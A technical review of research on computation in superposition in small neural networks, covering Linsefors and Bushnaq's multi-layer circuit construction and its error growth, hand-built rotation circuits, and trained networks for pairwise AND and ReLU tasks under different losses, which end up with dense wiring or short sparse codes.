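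Each neuron in the large network serves many circuits and receives this interference through the weights of each one. From the total interference, Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the large network needs about kT times as many parameters as one circuit, up to logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit therefore depends on the number of weights in the large network, which grows as the square of its width. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that information theory already suggests such a limit, because the large network's parameters have to specify every circuit. Circuits placed side by side would need only T times the parameters of one circuit, but each would need its own neurons, so the saving is in neurons, not parameters.

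Their calculation works for one layer but not for several. The proof goes layer by layer and assumes that the previous layer was right up to a small error. It counts interference only from the correct activations of the active circuits and leaves out the inherited error, including the small errors in all the circuits that should be off. A commenter on the post calculated that the noise grows too much from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq confirmed this in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (June 2025) and published a corrected construction.

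### Giving each circuit its neurons

The corrected construction has no residual stream, only a stack of ReLU layers. Each circuit neuron has copies on S neurons of the large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq choose these neurons so that

- two neurons of the same circuit never share a large neuron, because they are often active together;
- two neurons of different circuits share at most one large neuron;
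- every large neuron serves about the same number of circuits.

To meet the first condition, they divide the layer into q blocks of d/q neurons and put the first neuron of every circuit in the first block, the second in the second block, and so on. Two circuits can therefore share up to q large neurons, one in each block.

Within a block, each circuit takes S evenly spaced neurons. With S = 3, for example, one circuit might take neurons 0, 1 and 2, another 0, 3 and 6, and a third 0, 5 and 10. Any two of these share only neuron 0. A circuit on neurons 0, 10 and 20 would share two neurons with the third one, because its spacing is twice as large. The allowed spacings are therefore powers of S multiplied by numbers whose prime factors are all greater than S. No two of these spacings have a ratio that would let two circuits share more than one neuron. Circuits with the same spacing start at different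 neurons and share none.

With 557 circuits, blocks of 250 neurons and S = 6, random subsets would break the overlap rule for about 1,100 of the 155,000 pairs of circuits, which would share two or more neurons in a block. The even spacing prevents this. Linsefors and Bushnaq also shuffle the circuits' places at random before each layer, so that a circuit has different neighbours every time. Without the shuffle, a circuit that received noise from an active neighbour would pass it back to the same neighbour in the next layer.

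If a circuit has a weight w from one neuron to another, each of the S copies of the first neuron connects to each of the S copies of the second with weight w/S, so together the copies deliver the same input as the original neuron. If several circuits use the same connection between two neurons in the large network, their weights add up. To read out a circuit neuron, one averages its S copies.

The first layer is a special case because the designer can choose how the input enters the network. Linsefors and Bushnaq apply each circuit's first weights in advance and place the results directly on the right neurons. No noise has accumulated at that point. They warn that a trained network can do the same, so experiments with a single layer of computation miss the main difficulty.

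### How the errors spread

Suppose that each active circuit carries a signal of size 1 and that its weights neither enlarge nor shrink it. Circuit A is active and circuit B is not. Each of B's S neurons in a block is also one of A's with probability Sq/d, so the two share a neuron with probability about S²q/d. If they do, B's readout picks up 1/S of A's value. The mean squared leakage from A into B is therefore

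(S²q/d) · (1/S²) = q/d,

and k active circuits together leak about √(kq/d) into each inactive one. S cancels out, because additional copies make shared neurons more common but reduce the effect of each one. An active circuit receives leakage from only k − 1 others, so its error in the first layer is √((k − 1)q/d).

The second layer reads these results, including those of the inactive circuits, whose readouts should be 0 but are not. A circuit's weights stay in the large network when the circuit is off. They pass its noise on to its own neurons in the next layer, some of which also belong to active circuits. An active circuit again picks up q/d of the squared noise of each other circuit on average, but there are now T sources instead of k. The squared error is

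(Tq/d) · (kq/d) = kTq²/d².

This is the largest error in the construction. It starts as leakage from active circuits into inactive ones and comes back one layer later, multiplied by the number of inactive circuits. The table shows the leading terms and their values for 10,000 circuits of four neurons each, in layers of 10,000 neurons, when three circuits are active.

| Layer | Error of an inactive circuit | Error of an active circuit |
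|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(kq/d) = 0.035 | √((k − 1)q/d) = 0.028 |
| 2 | √(kq/d) = 0.035 | (q/d)√(kT) = 0.069 |
| 5 | √(kq/d) = 0.035 | (q/d)√(4kT) = 0.14 |

In layer l, the error of an active circuit is about (q/d)√((l − 1)kT), because each layer adds an independent contribution and nothing removes the earlier ones. The error of an inactive circuit stays the same, provided the network removes its noise at each layer.

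The number of copies, S, has no effect on these typical errors, but it limits the worst ones. If an inactive circuit shares a neuron with each of the k active circuits, its readout can be wrong by k/S, so S has to be several times k.

### Keeping inactive circuits off

Without a way to clear the noise, inactive circuits would pass it to one another, and it would grow by a factor of √(Tq/d) per layer, which is 2 in the example above.

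Linsefors and Bushnaq use the flat part of the ReLU to stop the noise. They assume that a little noise on an inactive circuit never makes its neurons fire. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive circuits then outputs exactly 0 and passes no noise on. Only the neurons of active circuits can pass noise on, and these are at most a fraction kSq/d of the layer.

Some noise still travels from one inactive circuit to another through neurons that both share with an active one. By the same count as before, each layer multiplies the squared noise on this route by

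(Tq/d) · (kSq/d).

*Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a value smaller by a factor of S, because its formula treats each open neuron as 1/S open. In the example, with ten copies per neuron, the correct factor is 0.048, so the noise on this route still decays quickly.

The assumption about small noise needs more care because the printed construction has no biases. A ReLU layer without biases cannot filter out inputs just because they are small. If it responds to an input, it responds a tenth as strongly to a tenth of that input. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge in a footnote that the circuits need negative biases, and say that adding two neurons to each circuit can fix this. Linsefors had also built a small network by hand to check the mathematics and found other details missing from the theory, but the June post reports no measurements from that network.

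### How many circuits fit

For the average error to stay small, kTq²/d² must be well below 1. To cover the worst inputs as well, Linsefors and Bushnaq treat the error as normally distributed. There are about T^k ways to choose the active circuits, so the largest error among them is about √(k log T) times the typical one, apart from constants. The number of circuits can then be at most about

d²/(k²q²),

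up to logarithmic factors. Each layer of the large network has d² weights and each layer of a circuit has q², so the circuits together can have at most 1/k² as many weights as the large network.

They estimate that a layer that only stores circuits' values, without computing on them, can hold the values of a number of circuits that grows exponentially with d/(kq). The quadratic limit on computing agrees with Adler and Shavit's construction, which has roughly d² gates.

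These calculations estimate the typical size of the errors but are not a proof. They assume that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated and that the errors behave like independent random numbers. The post also warns that the limit may not carry over to circuits that use each other's results. It seems to have had little outside scrutiny, since LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Comp-In-Sup*, lists no comments under it.

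### Rotations in a layer of 1,000 neurons

Linsefors and co-authors tested the construction in *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025), setting all the weights by hand. Each circuit receives a two-dimensional vector. If the circuit is on, it should rotate the vector five times by a fixed angle, chosen at random for each circuit. Otherwise, it should output 0. A plain rotation would not work, because it would leave a small noise vector the same size.

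Two of the four neurons in each circuit therefore compute an on-indicator α, which is 1 for an active circuit and 0 for an inactive one. Each layer recomputes it as

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α from 0.75 upwards, so it removes small errors. The other two neurons compute the coordinates of the rotated vector. For a coordinate that should be x after the rotation, the neuron outputs ReLU(x + 2α − 1), and the readout subtracts α. When α is 1, this gives x, since no coordinate is below −1. When α is 0, the neuron outputs 0, since its input would have to be above 1 to activate it.

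The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits, with S = 6. Each circuit used 24 neurons, or 2.4% of the layer, and each neuron was part of about 13 circuits. Together, the small circuits had 2,228 neurons per layer, more than twice as many as the large network.

The original embedding did not suit these circuits because they all have the same indicator weights, so the leakage has the same sign everywhere and adds up instead of cancelling. With one active circuit, a first indicator neuron that should be off would already receive about 0.6 on average, above its threshold of 0.5. Linsefors and co-authors therefore split the weights into an average over all circuits and each circuit's difference from it. They embed the differences as before. For the average, they add a small negative weight to the connections that a circuit does not use, which brings the mean leakage between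 circuits to zero. The signed readout for single ANDs cancels its offset in a similar way.

They counted a circuit as useless once its squared error reached 1, which is the error from always guessing the average answer. They tested every circuit alone, 55,700 random combinations of two active circuits, and 55,700 of three. The table compares the results with the predictions of their error formula.

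| Active circuits | Predicted mean squared error after five rotations | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3 | 0 |

The formula was accurate while the errors were small, as in the first layer with one active circuit. By the fifth rotation, the squared error with one active circuit was more than 30 times the prediction. Linsefors and co-authors explain this as a chain reaction they call a "seizure". Noise switches on neurons that should be off, and these neurons let through more noise, which switches on still more neurons. The chain reaction seems to start with the indicators of inactive circuits.

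A rough calculation shows why it starts so early. An inactive circuit has about a 13% chance of sharing neurons with the one active circuit, and its indicator then reads 1/6 instead of 0. That is below 0.25, so the circuit alone would remove the error. But a large neuron adds up the readings of all 13 circuits it serves and has only one bias to offset them. The negative weights remove the average of this sum but leave a spread of about 0.41, which is close to the threshold of 0.5. About one in ten of the first indicator neurons that should be off will therefore fire in the second layer. Giving the neuron the biases of all 13 circuits would not help, because it would then not fire even when one of them is active.

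### Why six copies

The allocation method allowed at most six copies of each of the 557 circuits. In a block of 250 neurons, 17 spacings satisfy the rule for S = 6, with room for exactly 557 circuits. For S = 7, only 11 spacings satisfy it, with room for 300. *Circuits in Superposition 2* shows by counting pairs of neurons that no method could give 557 circuits more than 11 copies each, though nobody has shown how to reach that limit. Each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs in a block, and no two circuits may use the same pair.

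More copies would reduce the worst leakage into a single circuit, but they would not prevent the chain reaction at this width. With 11 copies, each neuron would serve about 25 circuits, and the scatter of its total would rise slightly, to about 0.45.

A wider network would help more. In reply to a question about the post, one of its authors wrote that the framework works if T(q/d)² is below 0.004, but that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. At a width of 1,000, the condition allows 250 four-neuron circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. The experiment used 557 circuits, more than twice that limit. If the same condition holds at a width of 10,000, it allows 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 that would fit without sharing neurons.

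The questioner, Gibson, suggested spending more neurons on the indicators, or recording at the start which circuits are on and preserving that record. The author agreed that a different split between indicators and vectors might be better. Copying the record forward would also keep the indicators from failing in this task, but only because the same circuits stay on throughout. Linsefors and co-authors wanted a general method, in which the choice of later circuits can depend on earlier results. They also did not add layers just to correct errors, partly to avoid making the network deeper. Such layers can round an indicator to 0 or 1, but they cannot correct a rotated vector unless the circuit uses only a fixed list of angles.

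### Does every circuit have to use few neurons?

Linsefors expects that almost any way of computing in superposition over several layers gives each circuit only a small share of the neurons. She argues that the neurons of an active circuit must respond to changes in their input to carry the signal, so they also respond to noise from every other circuit that uses them. If each circuit used most of a layer, a single active circuit would leave most of that layer open to noise.

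For her own construction, the formula for noise between inactive circuits makes this precise. The factor (Tq/d) · (kSq/d) has to be below 1 for the noise to die out. The first part is the number of circuit neurons per large neuron, and the second is the share of the layer that active circuits occupy. Each circuit's share of the layer, Sq/d, must therefore be less than

d/(kTq).

If the circuits together have ten times as many neurons as the layer and two circuits are active, each circuit can use at most 5% of the layer. Since S must also exceed k, this condition again limits the number of circuits to about d²/(k²q²).

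The extension to all constructions is a conjecture, which Linsefors and Bushnaq call tentative. They say that a completely different kind of noise reduction could avoid it, and they had not examined layer normalisation or softmax, two rescaling operations in language models that might help. The other multi-layer constructions fit the pattern. Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layer uses about 50 of 10,000 neurons per feature, and Adler and Shavit's codes are even shorter relative to the width.

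The conjecture concerns how many neurons respond to small changes, not how many are active. In GPT-2, about 20% of the neurons in these layers fire on a typical input, far more than in the hand-built network. This can be consistent with the conjecture because two neurons can together form ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and also above 1, where both neurons fire, so noise passes only between 0 and 1.

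It also doesn't require most weights to be zero. In the rotation network, each circuit uses only 2.4% of the neurons, but the circuits' own connections cover about 21% of the weight matrix. The negative weights that balance the leakage fill in most of the missing connections from the indicator neurons.

Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, built a network that has no error when only one circuit is active. He divides the layer into blocks and identifies each circuit by a pair of them. The input vector starts in the first block of the pair. In the next layer, a large negative bias silences every block except the second, so the vector moves there, and the layer after that moves it back to the first. Each pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so b blocks support b² circuits. The network also needs neurons to store the pair and extra layers to load the input and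 unload the result. Gibson had tested a similar design only on one-layer circuits. Apart from the neurons that store the pair, each circuit uses one block at a time, as Linsefors would predict.

In the comments on that post, Gibson described another scheme that does not follow the prediction. The input could encode the active circuit's weights, and one shared general-purpose circuit could use them to run that circuit. All T circuits would then use the same neurons. He considered this a quirk of the problem's set-up, because the weights would be stored in the step that prepares the input instead of in the network's layers. A reader replied that this was a good argument against the set-up. The conjecture must therefore at least require that the layers store the circuits.

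Linsefors also had early experimental support. When she trained networks with one layer of computation, the circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the input, to imitate the middle of a deeper network, each circuit used far fewer. She had expected the noisy networks to use few enough neurons to let less noise through, but enough to tell the circuits apart. In a 2026 follow-up, Linsefors and her co-author Phil report that these networks instead used almost as few neurons as possible and did not maintain superposition.

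They attribute this to the training objective, mean squared error, which does not reward a network for keeping features apart. If a network must store three features in two dimensions, with exactly one active at a time, dropping one feature gives an average squared error of 1/3, the same as spreading the three directions evenly around a circle and using the best readout. The experiments support the idea that noise favours small sets of neurons, but the networks that showed the effect were not keeping their circuits in superposition.

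## Whether trained networks find sparse or dense wiring

In experiments on small networks, training has produced both sparse and dense wiring. Newgas's networks for universal AND became dense. Another network, trained to apply a ReLU to each of its features, developed short codes like those in the sparse constructions. The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, largely determines whether a network shares its neurons at all. It is less clear what determines how densely it shares them.

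### A dense circuit for every pairwise AND

Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 neurons on universal AND with 100 features. Each input was basis-aligned with exactly three active features, and a trained readout produced the 4,950 ANDs. The loss was the root-mean-square error, weighted so that three cases counted equally: neither, one, or both features of a pair were on. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights.

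Each neuron's weights settled near two values, with no visible pattern in which features got which value. In a typical neuron, about 75 features had a weight of 0.1 and the other 25 had −0.25. No weight was close to zero, so every neuron received input from every feature.

For a given pair x and y, the neurons fall into the same four groups as in the signed readout, except that negative weights replace the missing connections. Group A has the positive weight for both features, B1 for x only, B2 for y only, and C for neither. Newgas gives the following outputs for a bias of 0.05 when no other feature is active.

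| Active features | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only x | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only y | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A typical pair has about 560 neurons in A, 190 in each of B1 and B2, and 60 in C. For each pair, every neuron belongs to one of the four groups, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. Other combinations of the same groups give any other function of x and y, such as exclusive or.

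Newgas found this design at almost every width he tried, from 20 neurons to 10,000. Even layers with more than 4,950 neurons did not learn the exact design with one neuron per pair. With ten or more active features, training began to reach worse solutions, especially when the layer had no more neurons than features. One was roughly 0.4(x + y), a weighted sum that does not use the ReLU. When the three cases count equally, 0.4 is the best coefficient for such a sum without a constant term.

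### Why training might prefer it

Newgas argues that the dense circuit has less noise than the sparse construction. He estimates a readout variance of order s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d · log²m) for the sparse one, at the density Hänni and colleagues chose. The dense circuit therefore has lower variance as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m.

This comparison applies only to very large layers, so it cannot explain the experiment. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is about 1.5, which is below the three active features Newgas used. At this size, the formula for the sparse construction also gives a density of 0.67, which is too high to count as sparse.

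A direct calculation at the trained size still favours the dense circuit, but by less than a factor of two. With three active features and the typical weights above, the dense circuit's four-group readout has a scatter of about 0.06 when one feature of the pair is on, 0.02 when both are, and 0.11 when neither is. Weighting the three cases equally gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.07. A layer with 0/1 weights and the averaging readout can reach about 0.12, at a density of about 0.1 and with the best constant term.

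Weight decay also favours spreading the work over many neurons. Dividing a readout weight of 1 evenly among n neurons reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 1/n. Newgas suggests that this is why even the widest layers shared their neurons, but he reports no runs without weight decay, so the suggestion is untested.

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, and his earlier forum write-up, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, reports that the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Training the full network therefore started from a dense layer in which the ANDs were already readable, like Hänni and colleagues' Gaussian layer, and improved it moderately. This is weaker evidence for dense wiring than if training had started from a sparse layer and filled in the missing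 connections.

### A sparse layer with the same outputs

The weights are also dense partly because every training input has exactly three active features. Adding a constant c to all of a neuron's weights therefore raises its total by 3c on every input, and lowering the bias by 3c cancels the change. For example, subtracting 0.1 from every weight turns 0.1 and −0.25 into 0 and −0.35, and raising the bias from 0.05 to 0.35 keeps the total the same. The neuron's output is unchanged on every training input, but only about 25 of its 100 weights are now nonzero.

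In this form, the neuron outputs 0.35 if none of its 25 features is active, and 0 otherwise. The two forms are equally accurate, so only the penalty on large weights distinguishes them. The sum of the squared weights is smallest when the average weight is zero. If a quarter of the weights are negative and the gap between the two weight values is 0.35, this gives weights of about 0.09 and −0.26, very close to the ones Newgas found. He also observed that each neuron's average weight was near zero.

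The readout is dense in both forms because it uses all four groups of neurons. But the first layer is equivalent to one with a density of 0.25, so counting nonzero weights overstates how many connections the computation needs. This equivalence holds only if the number of active features is fixed. When Newgas varied this number, the weights no longer fell neatly into two values. He noticed no other surprising differences, but he did not measure how many connections those networks needed.

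### An apparent success with 50 neurons

The second line of experiments uses a task in which each output depends on a single feature. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each feature had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which carried the input past the neurons and added it to their output. The target for each feature x was therefore ReLU(x) + x.

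The simplest strategy for 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50 features. The trained network had a lower loss than this strategy and responded to all 100 features, so it seemed to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

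Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to the residual stream. The features' random directions overlap slightly, so reading one feature from the stream also picks up a little of the others. The neurons have to correct these errors, which makes their task equivalent to fitting

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is now the vector of all features and the matrix M holds the unwanted overlaps. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the entries of M between different features have a typical size of about 0.03.

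When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term, its loss went straight back to that of the simple strategy. This rules out the possibility that mixing only helped training find a good solution. When they varied the size of the entries in M, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose for larger ones.

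Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs and have no error bars. The network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M did not match the trained network's full gain, and they leave part of the mechanism unexplained. But a calculation independent of training supports their main conclusion.

### Why squared error drops half the features

The outputs of 50 neurons all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space, so the network can't produce any part of the target outside it. Without the mixing term, the 100 target values are independent and equally variable, so any such subspace misses about half of the target's total square. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, the squared error of a network with 50 neurons can be at most 1% lower than that of computing half the features and dropping the rest. So no choice of weights could have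 produced a clear gain without the mixing term.

With the mixing term, the target is larger in some directions than in others. If M is symmetric and multiplies the input by λ in some direction, the mean square of the target in that direction is proportional to (λ + 1/2)² + 1/4. This is 1/2 without mixing and 1/4 when λ is −1/2. If the entries of M are random and about 0.03 in size, λ ranges from about −0.6 to 0.6. A network can keep the roughly 50 directions with positive λ and drop the others, which lowers the smallest possible squared error by about a third.

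This agrees with Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons in the trained network mostly read from and wrote to the subspace where λ is positive. The calculation also puts the largest possible gain at entries of about 0.04, close to the 0.03 in their experiments.

When many features are active, a network can do slightly better than the simple strategy even without sharing neurons between ReLUs. The average target is then well above zero, so the network can lower its error by adding a constant to the outputs it would otherwise ignore. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained on dense inputs do this, and that a hand-built network doing the same matched or beat the trained ones.

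The same reasoning applies to Newgas's task, where 1,000 neurons must compute 4,950 ANDs, three of which are true for every input. If every error counted equally, giving each of 1,000 pairs its own neuron and ignoring the rest would leave an average total squared error of 2.39 per input, and no layer of 1,000 neurons could get below 2.34. Superposition could barely reduce the error, because the small errors on thousands of false ANDs would add up to as much as the error from missing the true ones.

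Newgas's weighting changes this balance by giving equal total weight to pairs with both features on, pairs with one on, and pairs with neither on. With three active features, there are 3, 291 and 4,656 such pairs respectively, so each true AND gets 97 times the weight of a pair with one feature on and 1,552 times the weight of a pair with neither on. Under this weighting, ignoring 80% of the pairs gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.52, against 0.07 for the dense circuit. The shared circuit therefore depends on a loss that heavily penalizes missing a true AND.

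### Short codes under a fourth-power loss

Raising the errors to a higher power also penalizes dropped features heavily. One error of 1 and 100 errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but with fourth powers, the single large error counts 100 times as much as the small ones combined.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, applied this to the task with 100 features and 50 neurons. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly the ReLU of each feature. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so an input had two active features on average. Active features took values between −1 and 1. The neurons had no biases.

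The network learned only half of the 100 features under squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well under the fourth-power loss. To compare the losses, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts.

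The weights under the fourth-power loss fell into two clearly separate groups. Each feature had large positive weights, around 0.34, to the 5 to 7 neurons of its codeword, and weights of around −0.02 to all other neurons. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. If we count the small weights as missing, the connection density is about 0.11.

To test whether codewords identify features, the experimenters took one feature's activations on its codeword and placed them on another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. The choice of neurons therefore determines which feature the network outputs, and the exact activations matter little.

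They also replaced all the weights with a description with only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and a scale for the output weights. Before scaling, the output weights are the pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the standard least-squares inverse of a non-square matrix. The table gives the loss of this and other networks relative to the fully trained one. The last column, the fourth root of that ratio, shows roughly how much larger the errors are.

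| Network | Relative loss | Relative size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Evenly arranged codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Random codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Half the features exact, a constant for the others | 26 | 2.3 |
| Half the features exact, the others ignored | 28 | 2.3 |
| Random network | 56 | 2.7 |

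The evenly arranged codewords give every neuron the same number of features. A search procedure then swaps connections to reduce the overlaps between codewords. These designed codewords work as well as the trained ones, so training does not seem to have found any special wiring beyond short codes with small overlaps. Fully random codewords make the errors only about 17% larger. In this case, training came close to the random sparse codes of the theory, though the theory covers a different task.

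### What the short codes cost

When one feature is active at a positive value, the network's matching output is only about 0.81 times what it should be. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, in which an active feature also raises the outputs of features that share its neurons. Shrinking all the outputs keeps this interference small.

The limit on dimensions makes the trade-off precise. If 50 neurons return a fraction a of each of 100 features, the squared leakage from one active feature into the other 99 outputs must add up to at least a². The total squared error is therefore at least

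(1 − a)² + a².

This is never less than 1/2, the average error from dropping half the features. At a = 0.81 it is 0.69. The squared error of the network with short codes is therefore at least 38% higher on inputs with a single positive feature, even though its fourth-power loss is far lower.

If the leakage spreads evenly over the 99 outputs, the fourth-power loss is (1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/99, which is lowest at a = 0.82, almost exactly the measured value. The loss therefore explains both why the network handles all the features and why it returns about four-fifths of each one.

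This affects how to read the network's even error across features. The published per-feature comparison measures the squared error of a feature's own output when its value is positive. By that measure, the fourth-power network is far better than the simple strategy on the features the simple strategy ignores. The measure leaves out the small false outputs on inactive features, which account for most of the network's total squared error.

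The result held under some changes to the network. Giving the features random directions in 1,000 dimensions, as in the original experiment, produced the same kind of solution. With only 50 dimensions, the errors were less even (a ratio of 0.20). With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 dimensions, the ratio was 0.06. For the last two cases, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only how evenly the errors were spread, not whether the networks used short codes.

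The variation in weights within the main network's codewords is also only partly explained. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But the weights still vary in a designed code where every neuron serves the same number of features.

### Channels in networks trained on one formula

Adler and colleagues looked for output channels in networks that had to give a single yes-or-no answer. In their first example, the answer was yes if at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each AND took its own pair of the 16 inputs, and the hidden layer had 16 neurons. Between two and six inputs were on at a time, and the answer was yes in half the cases. Training minimised cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers.

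Grouping the neurons by the sign of their output weight revealed the channels. Among neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights. One pair of inputs had positive weights on the same six neurons, another pair on the same five, and a third on the same four. These neurons also had negative biases, as an AND neuron should. The sets of neurons overlapped, so one neuron served as many as four ANDs.

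In neurons with negative output weights, the two inputs of an AND tended to have weights of opposite sign, so they cancelled when both inputs were on. If only one was on, the neuron could fire and push the answer towards no. These neurons help to correct false positives where channels overlap, and the theoretical construction has none of them.

Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. They took the weights' absolute values and paired each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This method correctly identified nearly all the pairs whenever the network had enough training data to answer new examples well.

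These networks had more neurons than ANDs, so they did not need superposition. Training still produced overlapping channels rather than one neuron per AND. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find overlapping solutions because there are many more of them, but they did not test this explanation.

A harder version used up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each, chosen from 32 inputs. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 neurons with positive weights for its output and all four of its inputs, compared with about two if the signs were random. As the number of ANDs grew, each one had fewer such neurons, and errors appeared once the average fell below about two.

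A simple count explains this limit. In a layer of 32 neurons, about half have positive output weights, and each of those neurons has about 16 positive input weights. Each can therefore hold four separate ANDs of four inputs, which gives 64 places in all. With 32 ANDs, each AND gets only two places. The network began to fail when it had about as many ANDs as neurons, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it did not really achieve superposition. They report that networks can handle many more ANDs of two inputs, because those overlap more.

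The wiring in these networks was also dense. About half of the first-layer weights were positive and half negative, and the channels appeared in the pattern of signs. The experiments support the idea that training brings a gate's inputs together on a shared set of neurons, but they do not show that the other connections disappear.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The experiments differ in many ways. The table compares the universal AND network, the ReLU network with the fourth-power loss, and the first formula network.

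| | Every pairwise AND | ReLU of each feature | OR of eight ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Neurons | 1,000 | 50 | 16 |
| Outputs | 4,950 | 100 | 1 |
| Active features | exactly 3 | 2 on average | 2 to 6 |
| Input values | 0 or 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Loss | squared error, three cases weighted equally | fourth power of the error | cross-entropy |
| Biases in the hidden layer | yes | no | yes |
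| Weight decay | yes | none described | none described |
| First-layer weights | two values, neither near zero | 5 to 7 large weights per feature | mixed signs, with matching weights for paired inputs |

Universal AND requires neurons that respond to combinations of two features, for every pair, whereas the ReLU task only requires each feature to have a recognisable set of neurons. With random codewords of five or six neurons out of 50, about half of all feature pairs would share no neurons. That would be a serious defect in an AND layer, but it helps in the ReLU task, where shared neurons only cause interference.

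Negative inputs may also matter. In the ReLU task, a neuron with a large negative weight for a feature fires when that feature is negative, although the correct output is then 0. Such weights would cause false outputs on half of the feature's active inputs. Newgas's features are never negative, so a negative weight can only switch a neuron off. This difference is hard to test in the ReLU task, because the ReLU changes nothing if inputs are never negative, and the task reduces to storing the features.

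Weight decay is the simplest difference to test. It favours spreading a computation over many neurons, and when the number of active features is fixed, it also makes some weights nonzero that could have been zero. Training universal AND without weight decay, on inputs with a varying number of active features, would show how much of the dense wiring remains. Adding weight decay to the ReLU task would show whether the network still learns short codes. Neither experiment is described here.

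The fourth-power loss explains why the ReLU network keeps all its features, but it explains the network's short codes less convincingly. Sparse wiring tends to produce occasional large errors, which this loss penalises most. On universal AND, the loss might therefore favour dense wiring even more strongly than squared error does, though nobody in these studies trained an AND layer with it.

Short codes have also appeared on another task. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), Gibson trained a small ReLU network to output distributions over a few words from a large vocabulary. The network gave each word a sparse binary code and approximately combined the codes of the active words, much as a Bloom filter does. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records the members of a set by switching on a few bits for each. Gibson measures error as mean squared error, which suggests that short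 codes do not depend on a fourth-power loss. He notes that he cannot fully explain how the trained network works.

The starting weights make the evidence for sparse codes somewhat stronger than the evidence for dense ones. Newgas's networks and those of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim all started from dense random weights. In the ReLU task, training reduced most of these weights almost to zero. In universal AND, the initial weights could already support every gate, so there was less need to change which features each neuron read.

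## What removing connections rules out

Removing connections from a layer usually just makes a gate's readout noisier, as long as some neurons still read both of the gate's inputs. Once no neuron reads both, no choice of the remaining weights can make the gate accurate in that layer.

### A pair that no neuron reads

Suppose that a layer has basis-aligned input and that no neuron reads both x and y. Keep all the other features off. Each neuron's output then depends on x alone, on y alone or on neither, so every readout R is a function of x plus a function of y. For any such sum,

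R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0) = 0.

We call the left-hand side the interaction of x and y. It equals 1 for the AND. Errors of at most ε can change it by at most 4ε, so ε must be at least 1/4, as the first section showed for weighted sums of the features.

The limit holds for any activation function, any weights and any number of neurons. Even with a billion neurons, if none receives both x and y, the layer computes this gate no better than the best weighted sum, which needs no neurons.

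The limit applies to the largest error, not the average one. If x and y are rarely on together, a network trained to minimize average error may do only slightly worse by leaving the pair out.

The argument also requires that the number of active features can vary. If exactly s features are active on every input, as in Newgas's training data, then x + y equals s minus the sum of the other features. A neuron connected to neither x nor y can therefore compute their AND exactly, as ReLU(s − 1 − the sum of the other features), but this takes m − 2 connections for a single gate.

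### The fan-in needed to cover every pair

A neuron that reads f features covers f(f − 1)/2 pairs, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs in total. If d neurons with the same fan-in are to cover them all, f must be at least about

m/√d.

For 1,000 features and 2,500 neurons, this approximate minimum is 20. The exact minimum is 21, because if each neuron reads 20 features, the neurons together cover at most 475,000 of the 499,500 pairs of features. Random wiring needs more connections, since it covers some pairs many times and misses others. The expected number of missed pairs falls below one only when each neuron reads about 72 features.

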